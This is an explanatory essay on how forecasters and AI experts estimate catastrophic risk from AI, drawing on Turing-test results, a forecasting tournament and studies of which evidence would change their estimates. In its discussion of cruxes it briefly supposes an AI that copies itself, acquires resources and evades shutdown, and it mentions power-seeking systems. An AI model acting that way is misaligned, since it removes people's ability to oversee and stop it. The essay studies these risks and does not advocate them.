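People also disagree about whether a system must be able to converse like a human to cause a catastrophe. If it must, the 95% in the table becomes 100%, and a failure that really shows the ability is missing lowers the belief to zero. But a pass still raises the belief only to about 6%, because harmless systems pass so often. If only 10% of them passed, a pass would raise the belief to 34%. Before language models, when no program could hold a sensible conversation, it was reasonable to expect harmless systems to pass that rarely, which may be why a pass once seemed momentous.

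A failure would also be evidence of safety only for the system that failed, not for the model its developer releases six months later. Humanlike conversation probably isn't necessary for catastrophic risk, since a power-seeking system could fail every Turing test. It isn't sufficient either. A commenter on *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines*, a forecast by a group with a strong record, pointed out that an AI could pass a demanding Turing test without being a serious threat, for example because it had no goals of its own.

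### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, put numbers on some of these beliefs. They worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and could win money for accuracy and for persuading others. The forecasts closed on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

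One forecast from the tournament looks like a spectacular mistake. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that superforecasters expected an AI to pass a Turing test in 2060, and experts in 2045. But the question was much harder than that suggests. Rose Hadshar, who gives the experts' median as 2046, quotes the full wording. A single AI system had to:

- reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test;
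- answer questions well across many fields of expertise;
- do well on interview-level programming problems;
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from no more than 100 hours of play.

The Turing-test passes of 2025 do not show that the superforecasters were wrong by 35 years. GPT-5 won 59% of its games, but its conversations were an eighth as long as the forecasting question required. Its interrogators were recruited from the general public, while "adversarial" suggests people who know how to expose a machine. The best current models almost certainly meet the question's conditions on knowledge and programming, but the question also requires learning a video game, which the Turing-test experiments didn't involve.

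Their forecasts may still prove far too slow. Their 90% range began in 2035, compared with 2029 for the experts. An undated forecast on the forecasting website Metaculus puts the first pass in a "long, informed, adversarial" Turing test at May 2029. It is listed beside an older Metaculus question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021).

The two groups also disagreed about danger. The table gives their median estimates for 2100, from a second summary by Hadshar.

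| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI reduces humanity to fewer than 5,000 people | 0.38% | 3% |

These figures cover everything AI might do this century, and they account for the chance that nobody builds a dangerous system or that people stop it in time. The worked example was only about what one system could do.

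After the tournament, the institute asked participants to suppose that AGI would exist by 2070, meaning roughly that cheap AI could fully replace human labour. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median estimate of the risk of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. Assuming AGI therefore multiplied the estimates by 3 to 4.5. If a Turing-test pass matters only as a sign that AGI is coming, it should multiply them by considerably less.

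The starting estimates may depend heavily on how the question is asked. In a survey of the public, people who answered in odds, such as one in a million, gave estimates of extinction risk about six orders of magnitude lower than people who answered in percentages. A commenter on Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed this out and asked whether the experts' estimates also partly reflected the question format. An employee of the institute replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team, but that it was probably smaller among people used to working with probabilities. It would have to be far smaller to matter less than a test result with a likelihood ratio of 9.

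### Did accuracy go with views on risk?

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters had done about equally well overall, and much better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat either a simple rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend.

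Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions on many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
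| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

We can use Bayes' rule to compare the two groups. On each of the four questions, the experts gave the actual outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. The questions aren't independent, because the unexpectedly fast improvement of language models explains most or all of the results. Treating them as independent would give a combined ratio of about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' picture of AI progress, but a fair ratio is probably much closer to the two to four from a single question.

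Even that ratio supports the experts only on the pace of progress. Experts on climate technology also expected faster change than the superforecasters did, but this made them less accurate. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilo in 2024, while the superforecasters predicted $4.50 and the actual cost was $7.50.

The institute had hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose long-term estimates to trust, but it found no correlation between forecasters' accuracy and how worried they were about the rest of the century. Accuracy may still be relevant to judging risk. Forecasters can predict a benchmark score from its recent trend, but they have no such trend for human extinction.

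### What would change each side's mind?

In spring 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find evidence that would bring AI-risk sceptics and worried experts closer together. Eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, spent eight weeks debating with eleven experts who were worried about AI. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried expert 31. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* summarises the study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The journal *Risk Analysis* published a version of it as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025).

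The sceptics' median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The worried group's fell from 25% to 20%, though many participants did not attribute their changes to the debate. Both groups could summarise the other's arguments well, so the disagreement wasn't a simple misunderstanding.

Participants then looked for "cruxes", questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off without human help. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, says that such a finding would raise the sceptics' estimate from 0.1% to 1%. That is a likelihood ratio of about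 10, close to that of the strong result in the worked example. If there were no such finding by 2030, the worried group would be reassured, because AI would have progressed for several years without this danger appearing.

But the sceptics gave the finding only about a 1% chance, so they did not expect to change their minds. One of the top cruxes would close only about 5% of the gap on average, or roughly one percentage point. The break-in at Hugging Face by AI agents taking a hacking test is closer than any exam score to what the sceptics wanted to see, but it doesn't show that the agents could also support themselves and resist a shutdown.

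Progress in many AI abilities was a weak crux because both groups already expected AI to outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100. The sceptics put the chance at 90% and the worried group at 88%. A record benchmark score therefore confirms something both groups already believe. They disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people, how often it would develop goals that endanger people, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

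The sceptics also gave a 30% chance to a group of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, including extinction and a collapse in human wellbeing. The worried group gave 40%. Much of the disagreement about whether AI is dangerous was therefore about when the harm would happen.

### How informative is a Turing-test pass?

One study estimated how much a Turing test result would change forecasts of AI risk. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about which events would most change their estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100, and turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight sceptical superforecasters and eleven worried experts then rated a selection of these, along with popular questions from forecasting websites. One of the popular questions was whether an AI would pass the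 Turing test before 2030 in a public bet between Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor.

Each forecaster estimated how likely an event was and how likely extinction would be if it happened. The researchers used these estimates to calculate the average percentage by which learning whether the event happened would reduce the forecaster's uncertainty about extinction. A question whose answer removed all the uncertainty would score 100%. By the same measure, the invented Turing test with a persona scores about 2%, and the invented test of dangerous abilities about 40%.

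| Event | Superforecasters' estimate multiplied by | Uncertainty removed | Experts' estimate multiplied by | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2050, AI kills over a million people, which nobody intended, and the response is ineffective | 23 | 6.3% | not asked | not asked |
| By 2030, AI systems cut many people off from money, voting, travel or other basics | 13 | 3.6% | 1.9 | 1.3% |
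| By 2050, developers shut down an expensive AI that has sought power | 2.4 | 1.6% | 1.4 | 3.0% |
| No AGI that tests and experts judge to be aligned exists by 2070 | 0.8 | 0.4% | 1.5 | 14.7% |
| By 2030, an AI passes the Turing test in the Kurzweil–Kapor bet | 1.1 | 0.3% | 0.8 | 0.15% |

A pass would raise the superforecasters' average estimate from 0.25% to less than 0.3%. It would lower the experts' estimate from about 17% to between 13% and 14%. This is strange because it implies that a failure would make extinction more likely, which people who fear rapid AI progress are unlikely to think. Only five experts answered the question, so the drop is probably noise.

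Every figure in the table comes from a small sample. The 13 in the second row is almost entirely due to one superforecaster, who would multiply the estimate by 100. The other seven would leave theirs unchanged on average. None of the differences between individual questions was statistically significant. But as a group, the questions from the interviews that resolve by 2030 were nine times as informative to the superforecasters as the popular ones, a statistically significant difference.

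The Turing test also scored low for a mathematical reason. Learning that an event has happened can multiply an estimate by at most one divided by the event's probability. The superforecasters already gave a pass a 43% chance, so it could have multiplied their estimate by no more than 2.3, even if they thought extinction was impossible without it. For the experts, who gave it 57%, the limit was 1.8. The superforecasters gave the million deaths only a 6% chance, so that event could multiply their estimate by up to about 17.

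This result is discouraging for anyone hoping for an early warning, because the events that would shift the sceptics' estimates furthest are mostly disasters or near-disasters. A test of dangerous abilities is useful partly because it might provide some of the same evidence before anyone is hurt.

### Have forecasters changed their minds?

People may not change their estimates in the way they say they would. The release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 provides a rough check. According to Astral Codex Ten, Metaculus forecasters' estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe rose from 6% in summer 2022 to 15% about a year later. The odds nearly tripled, a much larger change than any the participants in *Conditional Trees* attributed to a Turing-test pass. But when the institute went back to a few of the tournament's forecasters in May 2023, most kept their original figures.

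The superforecasters in *Conditional Trees* were similarly divided. Between July 2023 and spring 2024, two of the seven who took part in a follow-up raised their extinction estimates about fourfold, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. The remaining five didn't change theirs. McCaslin and colleagues can't say whether the two were reacting to events or had thought harder about the scenarios.

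*Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* reports that both groups, surveyed by the institute in April and May 2026, had raised their forecasts of AI's impact by 2040 since the previous summer. The survey measured impact on a scale that the statistician Nate Silver devised for ranking technologies. AI could have a larger impact without being more dangerous, though. The sceptics of 2023 already expected AI to outperform people at nearly all mental work, yet they put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at about one in a thousand.
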